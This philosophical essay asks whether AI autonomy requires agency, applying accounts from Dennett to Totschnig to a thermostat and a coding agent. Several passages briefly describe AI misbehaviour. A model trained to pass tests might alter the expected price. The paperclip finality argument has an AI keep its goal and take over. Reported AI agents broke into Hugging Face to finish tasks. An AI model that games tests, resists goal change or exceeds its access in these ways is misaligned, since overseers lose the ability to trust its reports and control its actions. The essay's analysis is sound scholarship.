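The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. This test, called taking the intentional stance, does not depend on finding hidden mental states. Dung uses it for the most basic level of goal-directedness. A table has no goals, because it doesn't move. Saying that a pocket calculator aims to get sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. But saying that a chess program wants to capture the queen can help people predict its moves.

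The thermostat is a borderline case. It holds the room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, so it fits Dung's description of goal-directed systems as ones that maintain a state despite disturbance. But anyone who knows the switching temperature can predict everything the thermostat will do, so attributing a goal to it adds very little. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report the criticism that the intentional stance is unsuitable for systems this simple.

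The coding agent easily meets this standard. Nobody could predict its next edit by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model, but anyone who assumes it is trying to get the tests to pass can predict that it will open the refund code when the refund test fails. If agency requires only this much, then requiring agency for autonomy does not exclude the coding agent.

#### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

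Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders sought an account of agency that covers artificial agents without attributing human-like minds to them. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, list the three features this account requires, which do not include having goals. Interactivity means that the system and its surroundings affect each other. Autonomy means that the system can change its own state without being directly prompted by an outside event. Adaptability means that experience can change the rules by which the system changes its state.

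A plain thermostat is interactive but not autonomous in this sense, because it changes state only when the temperature does. A "smart" thermostat starts a night programme by its own clock and revises its schedule as it learns when people come home. It has all three features, so it is an agent.

Under this account, the coding agent can count as an agent or not, depending on what one includes in the system. The model alone does nothing until the harness sends it text, and its weights stay fixed during the run. The larger system, made up of the model, the harness and the growing text, moves from step to step without the developer, and what it has read changes how it responds.

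#### Keeping oneself in existence

Barandiaran and colleagues think that an agent must draw its own boundary. A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Similarly, they argue, robots usually count as unified because their parts are bolted together and the designer judges the whole useful. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore mark themselves off. A living cell does this by building and repairing the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

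Individuality is the first of their three conditions. Another, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent must be the source of its activity. They consider measuring this by who supplies the energy, but that is too simple, because a gliding bird seems to be acting when it steers with slight movements of its wings, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. The remaining condition, normativity, is that the agent regulates its activity according to norms. In a simple cell, the norms come from its own survival, because pumping ions across the membrane can succeed or fail at keeping the cell alive.

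On this account, the thermostat is not an agent, because the homeowner supplies both its purpose and its standard of success, and it is not harmed if the room freezes. The coding agent does not qualify either, for much the same reasons. We draw its boundary for convenience, since the same model may be serving thousands of other customers at that moment, and a failed refund test puts the shop's money at risk but not the agent. A primitive cell does qualify, although it has no reasons for anything. An artificial system could also be an agent, but it would have to help sustain itself through what it does.

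#### A profile with five dimensions

Dung proposes describing a system's agency with a profile across five dimensions instead of looking for a single property. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). It may not make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency overall, since each could be ahead on different dimensions. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy but are fully agents in other respects.

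If we grant that the thermostat has a goal, it does surprisingly well on efficacy, because it changes the physical world without help. It arguably has minimal autonomy too, since Dung requires only that a system can set itself in motion. The coding agent does far better on planning, but it works on files, which Dung would probably class as a virtual environment and therefore rate low on efficacy. It also waits for the developer's request, and Dung denies minimal autonomy to ChatGPT because it starts only when prompted. If the shop had the harness start the agent every night, the agent would rank higher on this dimension of agency with no change to the model.

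| Account of agency | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Not an agent | Disputed |
| Intentional stance | Borderline | An agent |
| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent, unless it is a self-adjusting model | Depends on where its boundary lies |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Dung | Perhaps minimal autonomy and some efficacy, no planning or reasons | Goals and planning, little efficacy, starts only on request |

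Several of these accounts make autonomy a condition of agency, the reverse of the three-condition definition. Floridi and Sanders require agents to be autonomous, and Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as a kind of autonomous organisation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists autonomy as one of four properties of agentic systems, along with persistence, goal-directedness and operating in open environments. If these accounts are right, every agent is autonomous, but it doesn't follow that every autonomous system is an agent.

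"Autonomy" may refer to two different things. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-sustaining cells to human autonomy. In this account, autonomy appears first as self-maintenance and later as self-governance, which certain agents achieve. Someone could consistently hold that agency requires self-maintenance and that self-governance requires agency.

### Two attempts to separate autonomy from agency

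#### The self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system plans experiments and robotic equipment runs them. The AI system generates a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, and uses the results to generate the next hypothesis. The laboratory can repeat this cycle for a long time without human feedback. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call it autonomous, in the sense that it drives itself, but they do not think this makes it an agent.

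They think the laboratory falls short because nothing is "up to" it. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa or pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether or how to explore. They propose that three things always shape what is up to an agent: its history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its surroundings. The agent's actions then change all three. Agents also develop new goals while pursuing their original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking every object it meets.

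The laboratory shows that a system can have operational autonomy without being an agent, but not that it can govern itself without being one. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat agents as a subset of autonomous systems, and humans, who can live by rules they make for themselves, as a subset of agents. On their view, anything self-governing is an agent.

Even the first result depends on their account of agency. The laboratory interacts with its materials, starts the next experiment unprompted and learns from results, so it could well qualify as an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. A defender of the three-condition definition could accept that and deny that the laboratory is a case of autonomy without agency, but could then no longer use a demanding account of agency to exclude the coding agent.

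Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that language-model agents, as of 2024, had the kind of autonomy agents have. Developers tuned them for particular uses and told them which tools to call, so they were interchangeable examples of a type. Two copies of the coding agent, given the same request and the same folder, have no separate pasts that would make them behave differently. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil see a way to such autonomy in an experiment by Park and colleagues, who filled a small simulated town with characters run by a language model. Each character began with a paragraph about its identity and then accumulated memories, which influenced its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues made no such claim, and they reported that the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished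 what they knew.

The objection about individual history is weaker against systems that keep their experience between tasks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* now treats keeping experience in this way as a defining property of agentic systems. If the shop's agent kept notes on every repair for a year, it would come to differ from a copy working for a bakery, but it might still not develop any purposes beyond those its customers gave it.

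#### Agency and autonomy as separate levers

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as operation without the user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They separate the two because developers and regulators can adjust each without changing the other.

They compare two AI agents. One can only use a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and does many calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing, so it has more agency and less autonomy. Giving the calculating agent a web browser would increase its agency, while making it wait for approval would reduce its autonomy.

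The example shows that agency and autonomy can vary independently, but not that one can exist without the other. A rectangle's length and width can also vary independently, yet it must have both. To refute the claim that autonomy needs agency, Feng and colleagues would need an autonomous system with no agency at all, and the calculating agent has some. What they call agency also depends heavily on which tools a system has, so it is close to what Dung calls efficacy. Critics who say that machines lack agency usually mean something other than a lack of tools.

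A better candidate for zero agency is what *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls a "delegated system" rather than a "delegated agent". The paper names five elements that any agent must have. A system that lacks even one may still react, execute and optimise, and people may still authorise it to do things on their behalf. Suppose the shop authorises a simple script to pay every refund under 5.00 without review. The script works unsupervised, so it has operational autonomy, but it is well below any serious threshold for agency.

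Feng and colleagues could not describe the script in quite this way, because they read "intention" broadly, as an impetus for action, which software can have. On that reading, the script may have a little agency, and so may a thermostat. The claim that autonomy requires agency would then be safe from counterexamples, but only because almost everything that runs would have some agency. On a strict reading, many systems lack agency, and the script and the laboratory are counterexamples to the claim if it is about operational autonomy. Either way, a critic cannot use the claim to show that a system that runs unsupervised is not autonomous in the engineers' sense. The claim is substantive only when it concerns self-governance and a fairly demanding kind of agency.

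### Agentic, agentive and agential systems

Several recent authors defend demanding accounts and coin their own terms for them. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems from "agentive" ones. Engineers assemble an agentic system's goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning from outside, through workflows and tools, whereas in an agentive system these arise within the system itself. Xing and colleagues reserve "genuine agency" for agentive systems and associate "true autonomy" with them too.

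The coding agent is agentic by this standard. Its goal came from the developer's request, and the harness set the fifty-round limit and kept the text record of its work. The agent made some decisions itself, since it chose the order of its steps. But it learned nothing lasting from the refund problem. Downes, a writer on learning technology, quotes a passage from the paper that describes a fuller notion of agency, in which the system updates its own parameters from experience.

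It is unclear why the location of these structures should matter so much. A person who keeps appointments with a diary and follows a checklist at work relies on external scaffolding, and nobody doubts that she is an agent. A developer could also delete the round limit from the harness and train the model to stop after fifty rounds, which would make the limit internal without changing how the agent behaves. Xing and colleagues reasonably argue that internal structures help performance, because engineers write workflows for tasks they foresee and a system in the open world meets others. This is a reason to build agentive systems, but it does less to show that a system that copes well with outside support isn't really acting.

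Gardner and Baulin similarly use "agentic" for AI systems that seem to act on their own, but contrast it with "agential". Agential systems produce and maintain themselves and are fully autonomous, and the only ones at present are arguably living organisms. This requirement is stricter than Xing and colleagues'. A future program with its own internal goals and continuous learning might be agentive, but it would not be agential unless it also produced and maintained itself.

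Gardner and Baulin argue that broad definitions of "agent" include thermostats and even soap bubbles, which is a good reason to want a stricter definition. They also argue that talk of beliefs and plans adds nothing precise to a description of a language model, which works by transforming large arrays of numbers. This second argument is weaker than it may seem, because a chemist could also describe a cell without mentioning goals, and Gardner and Baulin would still count the cell as part of an agential system. For them, the difference between the cell and the language model must therefore be self-production, and they need a reason why self-production matters for agency, such as the one Barandiaran and colleagues give about boundaries.

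In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They separate basic, autonomous and moral agency, and argue that current AI lacks genuine agency and autonomy partly because it works within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. "Pre-programmed" describes the coding agent's overall task better than its conduct, since nobody had programmed it to look at refunds. Whether a system needs its own goals is also a separate question from whether it acts.

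### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think it is a mistake to look for agency in the system, as all these accounts do. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is relational, meaning that it emerges when people treat something as an agent and can vary with the observer and the situation. In an experiment they cite, some people regarded chatbots as agents after talking to them and others did not. Some languages also mark in their grammar who counts as the active party. Samoan, for example, can give clues to whether a speaker sees someone as an agent, while English can easily leave this unclear.

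One paper that Timaite and Castelle criticize is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), in which Chan and colleagues decline to define agency and instead list characteristics associated with having more of it: achieving goals without detailed instructions, affecting the world directly, behaving as if designed for a particular objective, and planning over long periods. Timaite and Castelle consider talk of "increasing agency" nonsensical because agency isn't a quantity. They also suspect that such talk is convenient for companies, which may later want to shift blame onto their products.

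If they are right, autonomy could still require agency, but whether a system is autonomous would depend on who is regarding it. The developer might treat the coding agent as a colleague while the shop's accountant treats it as a tool. The same run would then involve an agent only for the developer, and if autonomy requires agency, it would be autonomous only for the developer too. Timaite and Castelle could accept this, since they also criticize treating full autonomy as something a system can possess by itself.

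But people's reasons for calling something an agent can include what it does. The accountant, for example, may change her mind on learning that the agent found the refund error unprompted. The characteristics Chan and colleagues describe would also affect how much harm a system can do even if everybody agreed to call it a tool. Timaite and Castelle give good reasons to study who calls something an agent and why, and to be suspicious when the answer suits a seller. But those reasons don't show that calling a system an agent can't be right or wrong based on facts about the system.

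### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that what matters is how a system's capacities work together, whatever it is made of. In a University of Michigan working paper, revised in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that can be more or less developed:

1. representing the surroundings, its own state and the behaviour open to it;
2. having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them;
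3. estimating the value of each available behaviour;
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring them;
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. autonomy, which is exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton say these form a functional kind because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a modest sort. A grain of sand drifting in a current might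 trace the same path as the larva, but only the larva's path makes sense as the pursuit of a goal.

That comparison counters Timaite and Castelle, since the difference between the larva and the sand does not depend on who is watching. Chai and Railton also answer Xing and colleagues. They note that recent AI agents often consist of several components, such as a language model and a separate reward model, and they judge agency by what the whole can do. They also do not require self-production, so an agent need not be an organism. But they write that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

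On this view, the thermostat remains close to the light switch. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which also defines agency by function, explains that a thermostat has no representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. Its designer knew that heating warms a room and built the device accordingly. The coding agent has a much fuller profile because it predicted that an edit would make the tests pass, found that the refund test now failed, and changed its plan.

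Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would object that a scale with no threshold hides a categorical difference, because people rely on machines but trust agents, and they keep fail-safes in place for anything that merely resembles an agent. A functionalist can answer that a system's profile of capacities is a better guide to fail-safes than the label "agent". The shop needs to know whether its agent notices mistakes and how far ahead it plans, and it would need an off-switch in any case. This answer is persuasive about precautions but less persuasive about trust in the full sense, which involves expecting someone to understand why a thing is wrong, and none of the seven capacities guarantees that understanding.

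Chai and Railton's list supports the claim that autonomy requires agency. They define autonomy as the independent exercise of the other capacities, so a system with none of those capacities has nothing to exercise independently and cannot be autonomous. But this does little to help a critic who denies that the coding agent is autonomous, because the coding agent has most of the capacities. Chai and Railton say it lacks control over its final purpose, since for now an engineer sets the task and the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. A critic who accepts their account of agency therefore has to base the case against the coding agent's autonomy on where its goals come from.

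## Whether an autonomous system must set its own goals

Critics of the word "autonomous" generally grant that AI agents choose means and sub-goals. The coding agent that repaired the shop's prices adopted the sub-goal of correcting the refund code, which its developer had never mentioned. The dispute is about ends, the goals that sub-goals serve. The developer chose the agent's end, which was to make the shop's prices correct.

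Operational autonomy doesn't require a system to set its own goals, since even a level 5 car doesn't have to choose its own destination. Whether self-governance requires this is harder to settle, because self-governance means acting on ends or rules that are one's own, and philosophers and computer scientists have understood "one's own" in different ways.

### What makes an end one's own

Immanuel Kant held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on. By a law he meant a general principle, such as keeping one's promises, that a person follows because reason shows that every rational being could follow it too. A will that takes its principle from any other source, including the person's own appetites, is heteronomous. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers is heteronomous, even if nobody told him to pursue money. He is autonomous if he gives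 correct change because he sees that honesty requires it, even if he first learned the rule from his mother. Autonomy in Kant's sense therefore depends on why someone acts on a principle now, and depends little on who supplied it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) uses a looser version of Kant's idea, in which a fully autonomous agent chooses its own goal or principle. Someone who resolves to devote her life to knowledge or justice would qualify, but an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal would not.

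Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes ordinary desires from higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want. In one of his examples, an addict craves a drug but wishes that the craving would not move him to act. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he disowns. Another addict is glad of his craving and would renew it if it faded, so he endorses the desire he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but writers on autonomy adopted his idea that endorsing a desire makes it one's own. He also maintained that it doesn't matter how people came by the desires they identify with.

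To meet Frankfurt's criterion, the coding agent would need a preference about whether its drive to make tests pass should move it to act. A statement from the model that it is happy to fix prices would not show that such a preference exists.

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, two computer scientists, worked out a formal account in the 1990s. It builds up from simple things to complicated ones. An object is something with a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. If Goals(x) and Mot(x) are the sets of x's goals and motivations, then

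- x is an agent if it is an object and Goals(x) is not empty;
- x is an autonomous agent if it is an agent and Mot(x) is not empty.

The coding agent as described had a goal but no motivation that produced it. Suppose the shop gives it standing preferences for few complaints and a small server bill, and lets it decide each morning what to work on. If complaints about slow pages rise from two a day to twenty, the agent sets itself the goal of speeding up the checkout. Nobody requested that goal, so the agent is now autonomous on this definition. Psychologists and other experimenters can also use the idea. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites later work by Luck and colleagues for its notion of self-directedness, which combines freedom from outside control with generating one's own goals and means.

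The definition does not specify where the motivations come from. The shop's owner chose both preferences and could change them at any time. Totschnig makes this objection to a similar model by Witkowski and Stathis, in which an agent sets its own goals but a given order of preferences ultimately decides which ones it picks. He considers such goals merely subordinate. A defender of Luck and d'Inverno could answer that people do not choose hunger or curiosity either, and that we do not usually think less of a person's plans because they began with these motivations.

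### The argument from origin

The case against calling AI agents self-directed often rests on where their ends come from. Set out in full, it runs:

1. An AI agent's ends come from training and instruction, which other people control.
2. Ends that come from other people are not one's own.
3. A system directs itself, in the sense self-governance requires, only if it has ends of its own.
4. Therefore an AI agent does not direct itself.

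The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with a premise.

In *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" (quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?*, 2026). They think the goals belong "largely" to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. Suri thinks engineers could one day build goal systems into AI, with guardrails.

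The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is blunter, calling a chatbot "friend" "By no means autonomous" in the slides for a 2026 lecture, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. One slide shows the chatbot as a stack of layers. Most of it is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that its makers derived from human culture. The layers above are guardrails that the makers designed and trained, then the user and some memory specific to that user. The next slide, which contains the quoted conclusion, multiplies by two billion, apparently for all the users who share one model.

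On another slide, Bryson defines a nation's autonomy as the extent to which it controls what happens within its borders, adds that no nation is fully autonomous, and calls autonomy a continuum. If the same holds for machines, the fact that a model came from human culture and a company's training shows only that outside influences shaped it heavily. The conclusion that it has no autonomy at all needs a further argument.

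Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, which some people take as a sign that something in them is choosing. Rehak replies that developers deliberately build in the random parameters that cause this variation, so it is itself a design decision. That seems right, and even accidental randomness would not give a chatbot purposes, just as landing unpredictably does not give a coin purposes.

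But "come from" in premise 1 covers both ends that people choose and ends that they cause without choosing. The developer chose correct prices as an end and typed it in. If a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, the model may acquire a tendency to make them pass by any route, including altering the expected price. The company's training caused this tendency, but the company would be dismayed to find it, and it hardly belongs to the company in the way the developer's request belonged to her. A critic can still say that the tendency came from outside the model, but premise 2 then has to apply to everything that outsiders cause, whether or not they intended it.

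An agent that serves someone else can still have ends of its own. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses "agent-for" to describe an agent that acts for an external purpose that matters to somebody else. A solicitor selling a client's house is an agent in this sense. She may not care who lives there, but she governs herself as much as anyone, since she took the job for her own reasons and can give it up. The critic's objection to the coding agent must therefore be that it has nothing corresponding to the solicitor's reasons, and premise 2 has to support that objection.

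### Upbringing and hypnosis

A woman might become a doctor because her parents admired doctors and often talked about medicine. She didn't choose her first language, her conscience or the standards by which she later compared careers. If ends that come from other people are never one's own, her vocation isn't hers. Even if she reconsiders it at thirty and decides to stay, she uses standards that she also got from somewhere. To own her ends completely, she would have to choose them by standards she had chosen by further standards, and there would be no place to start. Premise 2, read literally, leaves nobody autonomous, so it is false of the ordinary autonomy that most adults have.

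Wheeler's handbook chapter *Autonomy* analyses self-governance as control and, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that being in control of something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer can't control the wind, but she can allow for it and even use it to bend a free kick into the goal. Similarly, people can govern themselves without having controlled their upbringing, if they can take account of its influence.

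The critic needs a narrower premise that rules out bad origins for goals but allows ordinary ones. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, distinguishes external causes from external impositions. All human desires have external causes, but only some are imposed. To show that imposition matters, he retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, while Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. The dean of their department disapproves and has Beth hypnotised until she is Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect. Both women now work late and are glad to be the sort of person who does. Intuitively, Ann is autonomous and the dean has severely damaged Beth's autonomy.

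The story raises a difficulty for Frankfurt's account. Beth has the same desires as Ann and the same higher-order attitudes towards them, so a test based only on their present desires and attitudes must give the same result for both. If Ann and Beth differ in autonomy, the difference lies in their histories. Philosophers call a theory of autonomy historical if it takes a person's history into account.

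A follower of Frankfurt can insist that the new Beth is exactly as autonomous as Ann. They can say that the dean terribly wronged the old Beth, and that our horror at this affects how we judge the new one. This reply becomes somewhat more convincing with time. If Beth has spent ten years reconsidering her habits, dropping some and keeping others, many people would say that her diligence has become her own. But a historical theorist can agree, because those ten years are part of Beth's history.

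Mele's own explanation, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is roughly that the hypnosis bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she cannot practically shed. He does not object to influence as such. If the dean had persuaded her of the pleasures of scholarship by argument, he would have changed her just as much without bypassing those capacities.

In a later case, Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom. She knows enough about the laws of nature and the state of the world to foresee that the egg will grow into a man called Ernie, who in thirty years will think a certain matter over and do what she wants. Ernie has a normal childhood and excellent self-control. Diana bypassed none of his capacities, because he had none when she acted. If we deny that he is autonomous, it is hard to explain how anyone else could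 be in a world where blind causes determine people's actions just as fully. If we accept that he is, then a being can be autonomous even though someone made it to carry out a particular act.

Bales leans towards accepting autonomy in such a case. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a creator god had designed him, and suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals with the being's flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. So although Bales thinks that creating AI servants would violate their autonomy, he does not accept premise 2 as it stands.

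### Training as education or implantation

These cases suggest several differences between education and implantation. Education works at least partly through the learner's own judgement, and the learner can later reject what it taught. It does not erase settled values to install new ones. Bales would add that it serves the learner and not just the teacher. Real schools sometimes fall short in each of these ways, so the differences are matters of degree.

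In one common kind of training, people or another program score a model's answers, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment happens whether or not the model accepts that those answers are better. In that respect, the process looks more like the dean's hypnosis than teaching.

Training a model also resembles early childhood. Parents praise a toddler for sharing long before she can assess the reasons for it, and few people think this ruins her later autonomy. The child goes on to question what she learned, and her parents cannot reset her when she does. The comparison therefore depends less on how training starts than on whether it produces a system that can examine and change its goals.

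Present systems do poorly by this standard. Science and Culture Today reports Suri's point that a language model learns passively, while people choose what to learn from. Giving a model reasons in conversation is the closest thing to educating it, but the effect doesn't last unless the product saves the text and feeds it back in later. Training has a lasting effect, but it changes the model whether or not the model has been persuaded.

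Whether training resembles what happened to Beth may depend on the stage. At the start, the model's parameters are arbitrary, so it has no values to overwrite. Bales sets the later stages aside in a footnote, allowing that systems built by machine learning might undergo something like brainwashing if training changes desires they already have. Suppose a first round of training gave a model a stable concern for honest accounts, and a second round replaced it with a concern for flattering ones. If the first concern counted as a value, the second round did to the model roughly what the dean did to Beth. If it was only a statistical habit, the model could not have been wronged, but the replacement was not a value of its own either.

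Bales offers two arguments that willing AI servants would lack full autonomy. He imagines AI systems about as sophisticated as people, which come into existence wanting to serve, enjoy it, and could leave whenever they liked. His first argument is that all of such a system's desires depend on what humans want. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and wants to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, but even she has some desires of her own, which the AI servant lacks.

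The other argument concerns why the system exists. A robot might love folding laundry and never think about its owner. If its maker gave it that love because laundry needs folding, Bales thinks its autonomy is still impaired, because the maker marked it out as subservient from the start. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on proper relations between people, an idea he takes from Joseph Raz. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends the opposite moral conclusion, that designing robots to want to serve human ends can be permissible.

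The coding agent's makers trained it to be useful to customers, so it would fail Bales's test about purpose. But his argument is about future beings that matter morally and have desires. He presumes that current systems lack moral status and says they arguably lack desires too. If so, the agent's training impairs no one's autonomy. He also deliberately leaves open whether "impair" means destroying autonomy or lessening it. His arguments therefore give a moral reason against building certain machines, but much less support for the claim that a machine cannot direct itself if others gave it its goals.

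Margaret Boden's account, which Wheeler sets out, grades systems' autonomy without first deciding whether their origins count against it. She asks how far an individual's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within it rather than by outside design, and how far it can reflect on them and alter them. A computer simulation of flocking birds illustrates the second question. Each virtual bird follows simple rules about distance and speed relative to its neighbours, and a flock that steers around obstacles emerges, although no program directs the flock as a whole. The flock scores well on the second question and badly on the third. The coding agent probably does too, because no engineer wrote its pricing strategy line by line, but it can't inspect its own numbers and decide to change them.

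Wheeler thinks that, besides scoring high on Boden's scales, a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in the light of experience. He admits that it is hard to say what makes a plan an agent's own, and suggests starting with the more tractable question of whether a system can, when the evidence calls for it, add new values and desires to those that govern its behaviour. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities that AI researchers already use.

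The critic could revise premise 2 along these lines, so that ends are not one's own when one had no part in forming them and cannot assess or give them up. This version is plausible, does not apply to the doctor, and seems to apply to the coding agent. But it changes the argument, because the objection to the agent is now that it lacks an ability. The fact that people gave the agent its ends matters only because it can do nothing about them.

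### Whether an AI could revise its final goals

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Their reasoning, which Totschnig calls the finality argument, is that a rational agent judges each possible action by how well it serves its final goal. Changing that goal would make the original goal less likely to be achieved, and no higher goal could justify the change.

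Suppose an AI has the final goal of making paper clips. It expects to make a million if it keeps this goal, and ten thousand if it changes its goal to making staples. Since it cares only about clips, it compares the two futures by counting them and keeps its goal. In Bostrom's version, the AI becomes superintelligent and turns the universe into paper clips.

If the finality argument is sound, a perfectly rational machine cannot choose its own final goals, however intelligent it is. People do change their deepest aims, as when a campaigner gives up politics for her family. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's side explains this by saying that evolution left humans with a muddle of instincts and social influences and no truly final goal. On that view, what looks like autonomy in humans is a defect. Totschnig finds this response partly plausible, so his main objection is to the assumption that what an agent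 wants is separate from what it believes about the world.

Totschnig first argues that a goal's meaning depends on beliefs. If an AI making paper clips used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it, it would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire was still a paper clip, and so whether to go on. Technical language only postpones the problem, because scientific terms rest on theories. Someone today who inherited an instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide whether to follow the words or guess what their author would have wanted with better knowledge. An AI that keeps learning may likewise reinterpret its instructions, and he thinks that for practical purposes this amounts to deciding its own goal.

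If an AI system reinterprets its instructions unpredictably, that does not show that it sets its own goals, just as a clerk who misunderstands an order has not chosen a purpose of his own. Such reinterpretation is still a good reason to worry about control.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI, one that understands the world broadly, would understand what goals are. It would know that it has reason to pursue a goal only if some value or principle supports that goal, and so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. In this argument, the machine really would be assessing its ends. But understanding that a goal is unjustified may not change what the machine wants. A smoker can be convinced that nothing justifies his next cigarette and want it just as much. Totschnig needs a reason to think that an AI that judged paper clips worthless would stop wanting to make them, and Bostrom's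 defenders can reply that Totschnig has assumed a machine built like a reflective human. The Ethics Blog (2022) similarly criticises Totschnig for projecting human self-images onto future AI, even as he faults others for picturing it as a version of today's programs.

Dennis (2020), writing as a computer scientist in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, disagrees with both sides. The finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. Real systems run short of time and memory, so they may settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected value. Their models of the world are also imperfect, so a system that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by accident. An accidental change wouldn't be self-direction, any more than a personality change after a blow to the head is. But Dennis also thinks that machines that reason in these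 other ways might sometimes change their goals deliberately.

Dennis also doubts that autonomy requires a changeable final goal. A machine with the fixed final goal of serving humanity might make paper clips while people need them, then switch to something more useful when it notices that they have enough. Totschnig would presumably say that this machine lacks full autonomy because its final goal never changes. Dennis thinks this is far from obvious. Kant's view partly supports her, because a Kantian person cannot pick a different moral law when the present one becomes inconvenient. Similarly, a parent whose devotion to her children never wavers does not seem less self-governing than one whose devotion could change.

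Dennis notes that Totschnig does not say clearly whether an AI would have to acquire its values for itself. If a machine can be fully autonomous with values that people imposed on it, they could in principle build one that is both autonomous and reliably friendly. If it must find its own values, they can't guarantee which values it will arrive at. The dispute about revising goals therefore leads back to the question of where the goals come from. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sorts autonomous AI into three levels and describes the highest as AI that can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight. It treats that ability as a reason not to build such systems. Someone may therefore agree with Totschnig about what full autonomy is and still hope that no machine has it.

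### Refusal as a test

A behavioural test would help, since nobody can look inside a system and see which goals are its own. An essay in Social Europe, published after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, which is close to self-direction over ends. Its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The author, who had proposed the test in an earlier paper, argues that the agents failed it because they went to extraordinary lengths to complete tasks that were often impossible as set.

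The essay acknowledges that people carry out absurd orders too, but says the point is "not whether one refuses, but whether one can". An official who stamps a cruel order has to overcome his judgement or at least his discomfort. The essay argues that the AI systems have nothing to overcome, because they have no ends that an assigned goal could conflict with.

AI models often refuse requests, and a chatbot will usually decline to help with a poisoning. But developers train models to do this, so a refusal may show only that the developer's instruction outranked the user's. Bryson's slides describe guardrails as additional context that suppresses bad outputs and that developers train by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

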